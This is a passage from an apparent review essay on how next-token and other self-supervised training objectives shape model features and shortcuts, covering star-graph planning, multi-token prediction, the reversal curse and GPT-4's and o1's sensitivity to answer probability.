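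The comparison with Qwen2.5-72B is weaker evidence about the objective. The captioning model received the images through an encoder trained on image-text pairs, so its captions contain visual information that ordinary web text lacks. The score of 0.184 is an average over three runs. A fourth run, with a different weight on one loss term, scored 0.121, and Balestriero and LeCun then chose the setting that scored better on this same test. The average over all four runs is 0.168, still above Qwen2.5-72B.

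Smaller encoders of 33 million weights, trained on the texts of 50 million images, help to separate the objective from the data:

| Texts | Matching masked copies of one text | Matching different texts of the same image |
|---|---|---|
| Alt-text only | 0.056 | – |
| Two generated captions | 0.092 | 0.096 |
| Alt-text and two generated captions | 0.063 | 0.125 |

Replacing alt-texts with literal captions raised the score from 0.056 to 0.092 with the same objective. When both texts for an image were generated captions, matching them instead of masked copies barely helped on this test. It did help a rotated version of DINOv2's vectors find the right captions for Flickr photographs (38.6% compared with 32.5%). The gain on the first test may have been small because the same captioning model wrote both captions in a similar style. Matching helped most when an alt-text could be paired with a generated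 caption, as the theory would predict, since such texts share less wording. The right pairs therefore seem to matter, but finding them requires knowing which texts describe the same thing, and web text seldom includes that information.

### Is agreement with vision the right measure for a text generator?

Balestriero and LeCun point out that what they call a nuisance is one only for agreement between kinds of data. Their example is a camera's viewpoint. No caption determines it, so a text model can't share it, but a robot that acts through the camera has to keep track of it. Style is also a nuisance in this sense, but a language model needs it to continue a legal contract. Much of what people want from language models, such as algebra or the plot of a novel, also has no counterpart in photographs.

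The matching encoder can't write text on its own. To produce captions from its vectors, Balestriero and LeCun had to train a separate text generator, and their best one was a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 language model. A test on which a model with 109 million weights beat one with 72 billion is therefore a poor guide to which would be more useful as an assistant.

The nearest-neighbour test may also put next-token models at a disadvantage. Multiplying every prefix vector by an invertible matrix, and adjusting the token vectors to compensate, leaves every next-token probability unchanged. But it can stretch some directions and shrink others, changing which vectors are nearest neighbours. Unlike a linear probe, the neighbour test can't undo this stretching. Some of the gap could therefore come from how next-token models arrange their information rather than from information they lack.

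Two other results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. In the earlier experiment with photo captions, Balestriero and LeCun equalised the variation along each model's 32 leading directions before measuring how far the scene determined its vectors, and the next-token model still came last. They also tested, without images, whether sentences that people judge to be similar have similar vectors. For encoders trained on photo captions, the rank correlation with people's judgements was 0.579 after training to match captions of the same photograph, 0.528 after matching masked copies and 0.430 after next-token prediction. Wording is a nuisance in this test too, and the test relies on the angles between vectors, which the same stretching would change.

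The results support the claim that next-token training makes the wording of a text more prominent in a model's vectors than training to match descriptions of the same scene does. This claim is narrower than the one about efficiency. Prominent wording is a defect when the vectors are used for search or for linking text to images, but not when a model has to produce the next word, because choosing the wording is part of that task.

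## What do these results predict for next-token prediction?

The experiments on images and speech suggest five predictions about language models. For each prediction, the table gives one result that supports it and an observation of language models that would count against it.

| Expectation | A result behind it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Models learn easy cues first, and learn them in place of harder ones where the easy cues are enough. | A few random bits shared by both views stopped contrastive networks from learning what the pictures showed. | Harder features appear as early as easy ones, or survive when researchers add an easy cue that solves the task. |
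| Models encode whatever a prefix and its continuation share, wanted or not. | Speech models that predicted later sound also encoded the speaker's voice. | A model's features carry no trace of an author's style, although the style helps to predict the next word. |
| Data and targets shape features more than the form of the loss does. | HuBERT's features changed with its targets but hardly at all with its loss formula. | A new loss formula changes the features more than new text or new targets do. |
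| The distance between the input and the target affects which features a model learns. | CPC learned almost nothing about speech sounds when it predicted two steps ahead, and much more with 12. | Models that predict one token ahead and models that predict many learn the same features. |
| A lower loss does not ensure better transfer when models differ in how they were trained. | Networks that solved 98% of jigsaw puzzles had worse features than networks that solved 88%. | Loss alone ranks models by their later usefulness, whatever their data, architecture and settings. |

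### Which expectations are already in print

Researchers often say that language models learn easy cues first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, reports that models fit the frequencies of short token sequences early in training and more complex structure only later. *Position* (2026) reviews similar findings but warns that models may learn some patterns first because they are frequent, not because they are simple. Simple patterns in text are usually frequent too, so a good test would need a pattern that is simple but rare, or complex but common.

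*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified transformer that learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest. The researchers then fine-tuned real language models on mathematics, giving extra weight to examples that a small model had been slow to learn. This raised accuracy by up to 18% in relative terms.

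Czinczoll, de Melo and Kallini (2026) also claim that easy cues can replace harder ones. They write in *LightMTP* that training models to predict only the next token can lead them to exploit local patterns instead of longer-range structure. To address this, they have the model predict information about several future tokens, so they also expect prediction distance to matter.

Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, measured how often nearby text is enough to predict the next token. They took tokens that a language model predicted correctly and confidently, hid the earlier text, and restored it step by step until the model made the same prediction again. In long documents, the last 96 tokens were enough in 75–80% of cases. Vakilian and colleagues conclude that next-token training is skewed towards short-range cues. They left out tokens that the model got wrong even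 with the full text, and many of those may depend on distant information. When they instead required the model to reproduce its full-text probabilities, it needed more context.

Work on images and text also supports the expectation about distance. *Heptapod* (2025) argues that an image model can't predict all the remaining parts of a picture by extending what is nearby. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) warns that predicting several tokens may still teach a model only short-range information. A model trained to predict its own next internal vector did best at predicting tokens up to 20 places ahead in short stories. But *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* points out that even in ordinary next-token training, later predictions can influence what a model computes at earlier positions.

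Balestriero and LeCun state the expectation about shared information for an author's wording and style. Extending it to everything a prefix and its continuation share is an inference from the speech results and the theory of pretext tasks. Wang describes a related effect in which training pushes tokens that occur in the same contexts towards the same vector and keeps tokens with different contexts apart. Wang leaves open whether other pretext tasks work the same way.

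Published results support only part of the expectation about data and targets. *LLMs on the Line* reports that pretraining text matters more than architecture, and even removing duplicate documents from one collection had a slight effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes three models of 6.9 billion weights that differed in how researchers had filtered their training text. Filtering removed knowledge that the researchers used as a stand-in for dangerous biology. Neither study varied the form of the loss, so the claim that the form matters less is an inference from speech models.

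*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* reports that, among models trained on 140 tokens per parameter, a weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) present evidence on the other side in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. They trained models of 14 to 600 million weights on fresh, repeated and paraphrased text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on later tests, whether they were trained on repeated or paraphrased text. However, the researchers chose the weight decay that gave the lowest loss, and they reported no fine-tuning. This suggests that loss is a good guide to what a model can do straight after pretraining, but it leaves open how well the model will adapt to further training.

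### What an easy cue leaves to learn

The best reason to doubt that easy cues replace harder ones comes from the loss itself. Averaged over text, the next-token loss is the sum of two parts:

$$H(p, q) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

$p$ is the true distribution of the next token given everything before it, and $q$ is the model's. The entropy $H(p)$ is the loss a perfect predictor would have. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the rest of the loss, which a better model could reduce, and it is zero only when $q = p$.

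A watermark that shows which way up a photograph is can reduce the rotation loss from 1.386 to zero, leaving no loss for other features to reduce. A partial cue in a text leaves some divergence between the model's predictions and the true distribution, so the model can still lower its loss by learning any feature that reduces that divergence.

Suppose a story mentions that Maria put a ring in a drawer, and a page later comes the phrase "Maria took the ring out of the". A model that knows only word frequencies gives "drawer" and "box" a probability of 0.01 each. The last few words narrow the choice to these two, with equal probabilities. The sentence a page earlier makes "drawer" 90% likely, since Maria may have moved the ring in between. With these invented numbers, the average losses at this position, in nats (the unit that comes from natural logarithms), are:

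| Cues the model uses | Loss | Entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 4.605 | 0.325 | 4.280 |
| The last few words | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| The last few words and the earlier sentence | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The last few words lower the loss more than ten times as much as the earlier sentence does, so the model will probably learn to use them first. Only the earlier sentence can remove the remaining 0.368 nats.

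That reward is small when averaged over a whole text. If one token in a thousand depends on such a sentence, the average is 0.000368 nats per token. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to estimate when a reward this small is enough. It treats training as if it selected the shortest message that describes both the model and the data. A more complex model takes longer to describe, but it is described only once, whereas a lower divergence shortens the description of every example.

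Suppose it takes an extra 5,000 nats to describe a model that can keep track of objects across a page. If this ability saves an average of 0.000368 nats per token, the total saving exceeds 5,000 nats after about 13.6 million tokens. If only one token in a million depends on the ability, this takes 13.6 billion tokens. Large language models train on trillions of tokens, so by this estimate they should learn many cues that a network trained on a million photographs would miss.

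Marty and colleagues tested the idea on coloured pictures of handwritten digits. The network had to judge whether each digit was above or below 5, and both colour and shape helped predict the answer. With few pictures it relied on colour, and with more it switched to shape. In another version, each picture had one of many small watermarks, which predicted the answer better than shape did but took more examples to learn. Networks relied on shape when they had a moderate amount of data and on the watermarks when they had more, although the watermarks would be useless on pictures from a new source. Across all the variations, the predicted and actual switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, and Marty and colleagues concede that real features are harder to separate cleanly.

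With more data, a model can thus replace a crude shortcut with a good feature, and later replace that feature with a complicated but unreliable one. The divergence argument weakens the expectation about easy cues but strengthens the one about shared information. Training favors learning anything in a prefix that helps predict what follows, including the author's habits.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* proves a similar result for longer passages. Suppose a test examines $k$ tokens at a time and can tell the model's text from real text, because it flags one more often than the other by a margin $a$. Then some adjusted model has a loss that is lower by at least

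$$\frac{a^2}{4k}$$

nats per token. A margin of 0.2 over 100 tokens guarantees an improvement of 0.0001 nats. If a model has the lowest loss possible for its size, and a slightly larger model would hardly improve on it, no test of limited complexity can reliably tell its text from the real thing. The proof is for recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, and it assumes that training finds the lowest loss, which gradient descent may not do.

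You can't tell from a real model's loss whether it has learned a feature that lowers the loss so little. Qin and colleagues fitted a formula that puts the unavoidable loss at 1.35 nats per token, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 1.6. For a model with 600 million weights trained on 30 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 2.48, of which 1.13 is avoidable. The interval for the unavoidable loss is more than a thousand times as wide as the 0.000368 nats in the example.

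### Prompts unlike the training text

The divergence is an average over text like the training data. A model's response to a prompt that almost never occurs in such text hardly affects this average, so the model can respond in almost any way and still have almost no divergence.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with a small transformer trained on strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They gave it prompts such as "abaa", which can't begin any valid string because an "a" follows a "b". The model still followed the other half of the rule, making the numbers of a's and b's equal, 43.7% of the time. Two other models, which received extra training on helpful or harmful examples, reached the same test loss but had very different success rates on these prompts, so the loss did not determine how a model would extend the rule. Reizinger and colleagues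 attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias, meaning the tendencies that come from the architecture and training method.

They also proved a version for prompts that are rare but possible. Many language models can work out a task from a few examples in the prompt. For any such model and any divergence above zero, there is another model within that divergence of it that gives the wrong answer when the prompt contains enough examples. Such long prompts are so unlikely in the assumed training text that getting them wrong adds almost nothing to the loss.

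The expectation about easy cues therefore holds only in a narrower form. With enough data, a model should learn to use harder cues on text like its training data, but the loss doesn't guarantee that it will keep using them on unusual prompts. In a story where Maria moves the ring 12 times, for example, it might go back to predicting the word that most often follows "out of the".

### How text differs from images and sound

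Text is already symbolic. The word "drawer" leaves out the lighting, the camera and the colour of the wood, so a language model doesn't have to use capacity on them. Results about colour fringes and pixel variance are therefore poor guides to language models. Results on feature suppression are more relevant, since suppression requires only that one cue be easier to learn than another. Text has plenty of easy cues, such as stock phrases and passages copied word for word.

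The type of prediction also affects which features a model learns. In contrastive learning, a network can often identify the matching example from any one of several features. Robinson and colleagues proved that an encoder can therefore ignore a feature and still reach the lowest loss. A next-token model at the lowest loss must give the right probability to every token, so it has to use all the information that affects those probabilities. This is a strong reason to expect less feature suppression in language models, though real models don't reach the lowest loss.

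Language models also keep using their predictor after training. *Next-Embedding Prediction Makes Strong Vision Learners* (2025) notes that a typical joint-embedding vision model, by contrast, only supplies features for other uses. Layers that specialise in the training task are therefore useful in a language model, and so is its sensitivity to style.

Larger models should show less of the suppression caused by too few dimensions or weights. But the watermark experiment suggests that more data also makes complicated and unreliable cues worth learning. Scale should therefore increase the number of cues a model uses, both good and bad.

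Ordinary next-token training has no counterpart to SimCLR's colour distortion, so a prefix and its continuation still share style, format and vocabulary. Differences between documents may partly compensate for this, since a cue that helps prediction on one website often fails on another.

Qin and colleagues describe paraphrasing as augmentation, but it works differently from colour distortion. They had a language model rewrite each document up to 16 times, for example as a table or a list of frequently asked questions. Each rewritten document has a single format, so its prefixes and continuations still share it. To separate style from content as SimCLR separates colour from objects, a researcher would have to change the style partway through a document. Qin and colleagues measured losses and test scores, so their experiments don't show how paraphrasing affects features.

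### From a feature to a tendency

All five expectations concern what a model learns and how well it transfers, not what the model will tend to do. For example, the expectation about shared information predicts that a model will encode that the person asking a question believes in homeopathy, because the belief helps to predict the rest of the conversation. It doesn't predict whether the model will agree, because the same feature can lead to opposite tendencies. The next message usually supports the belief on a forum for enthusiasts and usually attacks it on a forum for sceptics.

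The missing step is a claim about how the model turns the feature into text. Making that claim requires knowing which continuations appear with the feature in the training data, whether the model uses the feature when choosing tokens, and which of those continuations a new prompt makes likely.

The vision and speech results don't show how a pretrained network will use its features, because researchers train a new head on labels, and those labels determine how the head uses the features. Even within one network, the presence of a feature doesn't determine behavior. The label-trained AlexNet contained shape information but usually classified images by texture.

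An argument about a model's behaviour has to consider the training task, the training text, the architecture, and what happens when people use the predictor for something else. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) does this. It predicted that a model would do better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant. GPT-4, then a leading model, decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. Probing the model's features could not have tested this prediction, because it depends on how the model produces its output.

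McCoy and colleagues left post-training out of their analysis. They reasoned that next-word prediction takes up much more of training and so probably does more to shape a model's basic nature. This assumption is riskier for a model's tendencies than for its features. For example, a developer could train a model to correct people who believe in homeopathy, and the model might still recognise them using the same feature it used before.

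## Which shortcuts does next-token training teach?

Next-sentence prediction, a pretext task for text, failed too. The language model BERT trained on it in addition to filling in hidden words. The model received two passages and had to decide whether the second followed the first in the original text. In half of the examples it did, and in the other half the second passage came from a different document. BERT's designers hoped this would teach the model how sentences relate, which it needs to know to judge whether one sentence implies another.

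Topic is usually enough to solve the task, since a paragraph about volcanoes rarely continues with tax law. Doersch and colleagues had rejected the equivalent task for images, because lighting and colour reveal that a patch comes from another photograph. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, replaced next-sentence prediction with sentence-order prediction. The two passages always come from the same place in the same document, but sometimes in the wrong order, so the topic no longer helps. They trained three small models that differed only in the extra task:

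| Extra task | Next-sentence accuracy | Sentence-order accuracy | Average on five language tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 53.3% | 79.0 |
| Next sentence | 90.5% | 52.0% | 79.2 |
| Sentence order | 78.9% | 86.5% | 80.1 |

The model trained on next-sentence prediction did no better than chance at judging sentence order, so it had apparently learned only to compare topics. Learning this had little effect, good or bad. Lan and colleagues suggest that filling in hidden words had already taught the model about topics. Training on sentence order helped most on RACE, a set of school exam questions, where it raised the score from 61.7 to 64.0.

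The choice of false examples caused this shortcut, as it did for the speech models that could find the right frame by recognising the voice. Next-token prediction has no false examples for a researcher to choose, but teacher forcing can also create a shortcut because it puts the earlier part of the right answer into the input.

### A path through a star-shaped graph

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a puzzle to show how next-token training can teach a shortcut. The puzzle is a graph in which several arms lead away from a start node, and the goal is the last node of one arm. The model receives the start, the goal and a shuffled list of the graph's edges, and has to write out the path from start to goal.

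Take a graph with two arms and the arrows 7→4, 5→8, 3→9, 2→7, 8→3 and 5→2. The start is 5 and the goal is 4, so the answer is 5, 2, 7, 4. During training, the model sees the true path up to each point:

| Path so far | Next node | Arrows from the last node | Loss if the model only follows arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 5→8 and 5→2 | 0.693 |
| 5, 2 | 7 | 2→7 | 0 |
| 5, 2, 7 | 4 | 7→4 | 0 |

After the first step, the model can find each node by looking up the only arrow that leaves the previous node. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The look-up doesn't help with the first step, where the model has to choose an arm.

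The model can easily make that choice by starting at the goal and working backwards from 4 to 7 to 2, because each node has only one arrow leading into it. This is the right solution and would remove the remaining 0.693 nats of loss, but training may not find it.

The look-up has already reduced the loss on the later nodes to zero, so only the loss on the first node can train the model in the whole procedure of working backward from the goal. Without the look-up, the losses on the later nodes would train it on the backward steps one at a time. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that a partly correct procedure gets no credit, because one wrong step usually leads to an unrelated node. If there are ten possible operations for each of five steps, the model has to find one combination out of 100,000. Their proof that the search takes exponential time depends on this all-or-nothing assumption.

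A small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 and the non-transformer Mamba all learned to fit 200,000 training graphs of the same shape with different node numbers, presumably by memorising the first steps. On new graphs of that shape, their accuracy was about the same as picking an arm at random.

One experiment tested whether the models were using the look-up by giving them a randomly chosen first node. In almost all settings, the models followed that arm to its end nearly 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. Even models trained from scratch could learn to write the path backwards, from goal to start, so the architectures were capable of finding it.

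Another experiment replaced the true path in the input with uninformative tokens, which removed the look-up. This made the task so hard that most models couldn't even fit the training graphs. But on some of the easier graphs, the models fit the training graphs and also solved new ones. These models learned the nodes near the goal first, as expected if they were working backwards.

In the star graph, the model never learns to predict the first step. This failure is different from the accumulation of small errors as a model writes, a common objection which assumes that the model has learned to predict each token well. With a 1% chance of error per token, for example, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is about 87%.

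### Is teacher forcing to blame?

Mamba fails in the same way as the transformers, so the transformer architecture isn't the main cause. Teacher forcing makes the look-up possible, but *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund) showed that models can still learn the task with teacher forcing in some other settings. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) attributes the difficulty partly to the task being too minimal for a model to break into easier parts.

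It also matters whether the model reads the graph in its prompt or has memorised it. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained models to memorise the arrows of a single huge star graph and to write the full paths to some of its end nodes. They then tested the models on other end nodes, using prompts that named only the end node. Both transformers and Mamba learned to find the paths, even though they were still trained on next-token prediction and the first step was still the hardest.

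The explanation seems to be the vectors that the models learned for the nodes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that these vectors reflected how many steps apart two nodes were, even for nodes that never appeared together in training. A model can then choose the right arm by comparing vectors, without tracing every arrow. They couldn't fully explain why training produces such vectors. But their result shows that next-token prediction can teach the first step when the graph is stored in the model's weights, though it fails when each prompt contains a new graph.

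The star graph is therefore evidence that teacher forcing can remove a training signal, but weaker evidence that it usually does. In an online FAQ, Nagarajan concedes that the dramatic failure requires arms that don't branch, and that language isn't like this. Earlier words in a sentence rarely determine the rest. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture a similar problem in fiction. A writer may plan a backstory before writing the conflict it will resolve, but a model given both can learn to write the resolution without learning to plan. They acknowledge that this conjecture is hard to test.

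### Predicting several tokens at once

In multi-token prediction, the model predicts the next $k$ tokens from the same prefix, using a separate output head for each. The loss is the average over the heads:

$$\mathcal{L}^{(k)} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k} \ln p_{\theta,m}(x_{t+m}\mid x_{\le t})$$

Here $p_{\theta,m}$ is the probability from head $m$, and $T$ is the number of positions. With $k = 1$, this is ordinary next-token prediction.

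In the small graph, a second head has to predict 7 when the model has seen only the start, 5. It can't follow the arrow from 2, because 2 isn't in the input yet. The simplest solution is to find the arrow that ends at the goal, 7→4. Finding 2 then takes only one more backward step. Ordinary next-token training can also make a model compute things early that help only with later tokens, but here the look-up makes this unnecessary.

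Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, tested this on star graphs with two arms. Models that predicted two tokens reached 100% accuracy after training on 500,000 examples. Next-token models stayed at 50% however many examples or weights they had. At test time, all the models used only the first head and wrote one token at a time, so the improvement came from training rather than from a different way of writing the answer.

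Huang and colleagues proved that multi-token training leads a simplified two-layer transformer to reason backward. The first layer attends to the goal, and the second finds the node that points to it. The second prediction head gives the first layer its own training signal, whereas in next-token training each layer's signal depends on what the other has learned. Huang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in a standard eight-layer transformer.

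They also designed a binary-tree task in which the path branches at every intermediate node, so the model can't just follow the only arrow. On this task, next-token models improved with more data and more weights. One likely reason is that the choices near the goal are easy and can teach the model part of what it needs for the earlier ones. Multi-token models still did better in most settings, especially with little data or few weights, so their advantage doesn't come only from removing the look-up.

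Two other puzzles gave very different results. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. In 3-SAT, it assigns true or false to a set of variables so that every condition in a list holds. The table shows accuracy by the number of tokens predicted during training:

| Tokens predicted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 60.3% | 60.4% | 63.2% | 62.8% | 64.9% |
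| 3-SAT | 10.4% | 28.2% | 69.5% | 82.8% | 87.5% |

The 3-SAT result strongly supports the expectation that prediction distance affects what a model learns. The Countdown result suggests that the benefit can be small. Each model was trained on a single kind of puzzle, so the results don't show how much general language models would gain. But some large models, including DeepSeek-V3, already use a form of multi-token prediction.

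### Predicting the next internal vector

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* describes a different addition to next-token training. Let $h_t$ be the vector in the model's final layer after $t$ tokens. A small extra network receives $h_t$ and the true next token, and predicts the vector that the model will produce after that token. The prediction is $\hat{h}_{t+1}$, and the loss has three terms:

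$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} + \lambda_1 D(h_{t+1}, \hat{h}_{t+1}) + \lambda_2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid h_{t+1})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid \hat{h}_{t+1})\big)$$

The first term is the usual next-token loss. The second penalises differences between the true and predicted vectors, and the third penalises differences between the token probabilities they produce. The two $\lambda$s weight the second and third terms. Training treats the true vector as a fixed target, so the model can't make the task easier by changing the target. In practice, the extra network predicts several steps ahead from its own earlier predictions. The model doesn't need this network to generate text after training.

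The paper proves that, if both the token probabilities and the vector predictions are perfect, $h_t$ must be a belief state, meaning that it contains all the information in the prefix that helps to predict the rest of the text. This is because $h_t$ is enough to predict the next token, $h_t$ and that token are enough to predict the next vector, and the same steps repeat to the end of the text. An ordinary transformer doesn't have to gather this information into one vector, because it can attend to the earlier tokens again.

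In the star graph, the extra network has no access to the list of arrows, so the vector at the start node must contain the nodes that follow each possible first step. However, it could contain both arms without showing which one leads to the goal. The theorem assumes that the model already predicts the first step correctly, so it doesn't show that training will teach the model that step. The paper's experiments are more direct evidence that the method helps, because models trained with it planned better than models trained with next-token prediction.

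A model could also solve the star graph by writing out intermediate steps. It could list the path backwards from the goal and then write it forwards, which would turn the hard first step into a series of look-ups. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that their task requires this reasoning before the first token but provides no examples of it. Reasoning training should help if it teaches the model to write the backward path first.

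### Facts learned in one direction

A language model that learns "Alice's child is Bob" may be unable to say who Bob's parent is, a failure researchers call the reversal curse. Next-token training on this sentence teaches the model to predict "Bob" after "Alice" but gives it no practice in predicting "Alice" after "Bob". The failure isn't a shortcut in the strict sense, because the model hasn't used an easy cue in place of a better one.

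Earlier work reviewed in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) found that strong models can often reverse a fact given in the prompt, even if they can't reverse one stored in their weights. Researchers have also proved that a simplified one-layer model can learn a fact in the forward direction almost perfectly while doing no better than chance in reverse.

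Masked diffusion models have much less trouble with reversal. They train on text with random tokens hidden, and generate text by starting with hidden tokens and filling them in over several steps. They can use words on both sides of a gap, so they can learn to predict "Alice" in "[hidden]'s child is Bob". This may not fully explain the difference, because the question "Bob's parent is [hidden]" has the names in the opposite order. Jeon and colleagues asked why learning to fill the first gap should help with the second.

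In their one-layer model, the word $B$ at position $j$ adds the following amount to the score of the answer $A$ at the hidden position $i$:

$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$$

$Y_{A,B}$ is how strongly $B$ supports $A$, and $\alpha_{i,j}$ is how much the hidden position attends to $B$. Only the attention depends on word order, so training on the forward sentence increases the same $Y_{A,B}$ that the reversed question uses. A next-token model trained on that sentence increases $Y_{B,A}$ instead, because it predicts $B$ from $A$.

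Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models on pairs of lowercase and uppercase letters, always with the lowercase letter first. A masked model recovered the lowercase letter in 34% to 56% of reversed sequences, depending on their length. A next-token model learned the forward order almost perfectly but scored 0% in reverse at every length.

They then changed only how the masked model represented position:

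| Position encoding | Forward, 10 tokens | Reverse, 10 tokens | Reverse, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute positions | 98.3% | 11.5% | 27.8% |
| RoPE | 99.3% | 43.1% | 55.7% |
| ALiBi | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.5% |

With learned absolute positions, the model adds a position vector to each word's vector, so the support $B$ gives to $A$ depends on $B$'s position. RoPE and ALiBi affect only the attention. ALiBi adds an amount that depends on distance to each attention score, while RoPE changes how the query and key vectors match, so less of what the model learns carries over with RoPE than with ALiBi.

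Masked training doesn't guarantee that a model can reverse a fact. The objective determines which direction the model is trained on, and the architecture affects whether it also improves in the other direction. In LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, training on forward statements also raised the probability of the right answer to reversed questions. That probability stayed below the one for forward questions, so diffusion reduces the reversal curse but doesn't remove it.

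Training data can also prevent the reversal curse. To avoid it, Noroozizadeh and colleagues found it important to have their models memorise arrows in both directions. A larger collection of text is more likely to state a fact both ways, but a larger model trained on the same one-way statements gets no extra practice in the other direction. Reasoning may help if the model can first recall the original sentence and then use it as part of the prompt. It is less likely to help when the question gives only "Bob" and the model needs "Alice" to recall the sentence.

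### Why a likely answer is easier

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues derived their prediction about likely answers from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) \propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

For a coded message, the first factor on the right measures how well a proposed answer fits the code, and the second measures how likely that answer is as text, regardless of the message. If the model knew the code perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, so the second wouldn't matter. A model with imperfect knowledge of the code gives some wrong answers a first factor above zero, so the second factor affects which answer it chooses.

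Suppose the correct answer is an odd sentence with a first factor of 0.9. A wrong but ordinary sentence has a first factor of only 0.01 but is 1,000 times as common. The weights are 0.9 and 10, so the model gives the correct answer a probability of about 8%. If better knowledge of the code lowers the wrong sentence's first factor to 0.00001, the correct answer's probability rises to about 99%, even though the model's preference for common text hasn't changed.

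To test the prediction, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news service. They made less likely versions by replacing some of the words, and still less likely ones by shuffling the result. GPT-4's cipher scores of 51% and 13% came from the most and least likely of these sentences. Its accuracy at reversing a list of words also fell, from 97% to 53%. In another example, from *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text.

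Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. GPT-4 translated 42% of sentences correctly into the usual form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, but only 23% into a less common variant that is equally simple. The likelihood of the input had a weaker effect. Accuracy at encoding sentences was 21% for likely sentences and 11% for unlikely ones.

McCoy and colleagues compared easier and harder cases, and did not claim that language models can't do the tasks. They mostly used simple prompts, although asking a model to work step by step can make it much more accurate. The effect comes from both the training objective, which rewards the model for matching how common different texts are, and the data, which determines which texts are common. Favouring a common answer is reasonable when a model is unsure, so the error lies in its imperfect knowledge of the task.

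In 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1 did much better than earlier models on many of the same tests, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also used more reasoning tokens for unlikely answers on all four tasks tested.

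In o1, the effect of task frequency had almost disappeared. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, though it used far more tokens for the second letters. A difference reappeared on harder tasks. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. Reasoning training therefore reduced the effect of probability but did not remove it.

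### Newer models

Newer models make far fewer mistakes on at least one similar task. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models on five letter-counting questions, each asked many times. Accuracy was 80.3% without reasoning and 99.3% with a high level of reasoning. Two Claude models answered every question correctly in both settings. The study didn't compare common and rare answers, but answer frequency can't have lowered the accuracy of a model that made no mistakes. An effect could still appear on harder questions, as it did for o1.

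Language models still made many errors on probability puzzles in June 2026. *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight models, each with and without chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model works through a problem before answering. Average accuracy was 0.96 on 50 standard exercises but 0.59 on 20 problems with counterintuitive answers. The standard exercises came from a widely used textbook, so models may have seen them in training. The other problems were designed to mislead intuition and may also have been harder in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of familiarity alone.

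A better test of familiarity compared classic puzzles with disguised versions that had the same structure. Accuracy was more than 20% lower on average on the disguised versions. The true effect of familiarity may be larger, because some of the stronger models recognised the original puzzles despite the disguise.

One puzzle in the study resembled the classic Monty Hall problem but had the opposite answer. In the classic problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to win a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat, and the contestant should then switch doors. In the new version, two sheep replace the goats, and the contestant wants the valuable "golden" sheep instead of the car. The host can't tell the sheep apart and opens a random unchosen door that has a sheep behind it. The sheep turns out to be the ordinary one.

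| Behind the chosen door | Chance that the host shows the ordinary sheep | Probability after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ordinary sheep | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1/2 | 1/3 |

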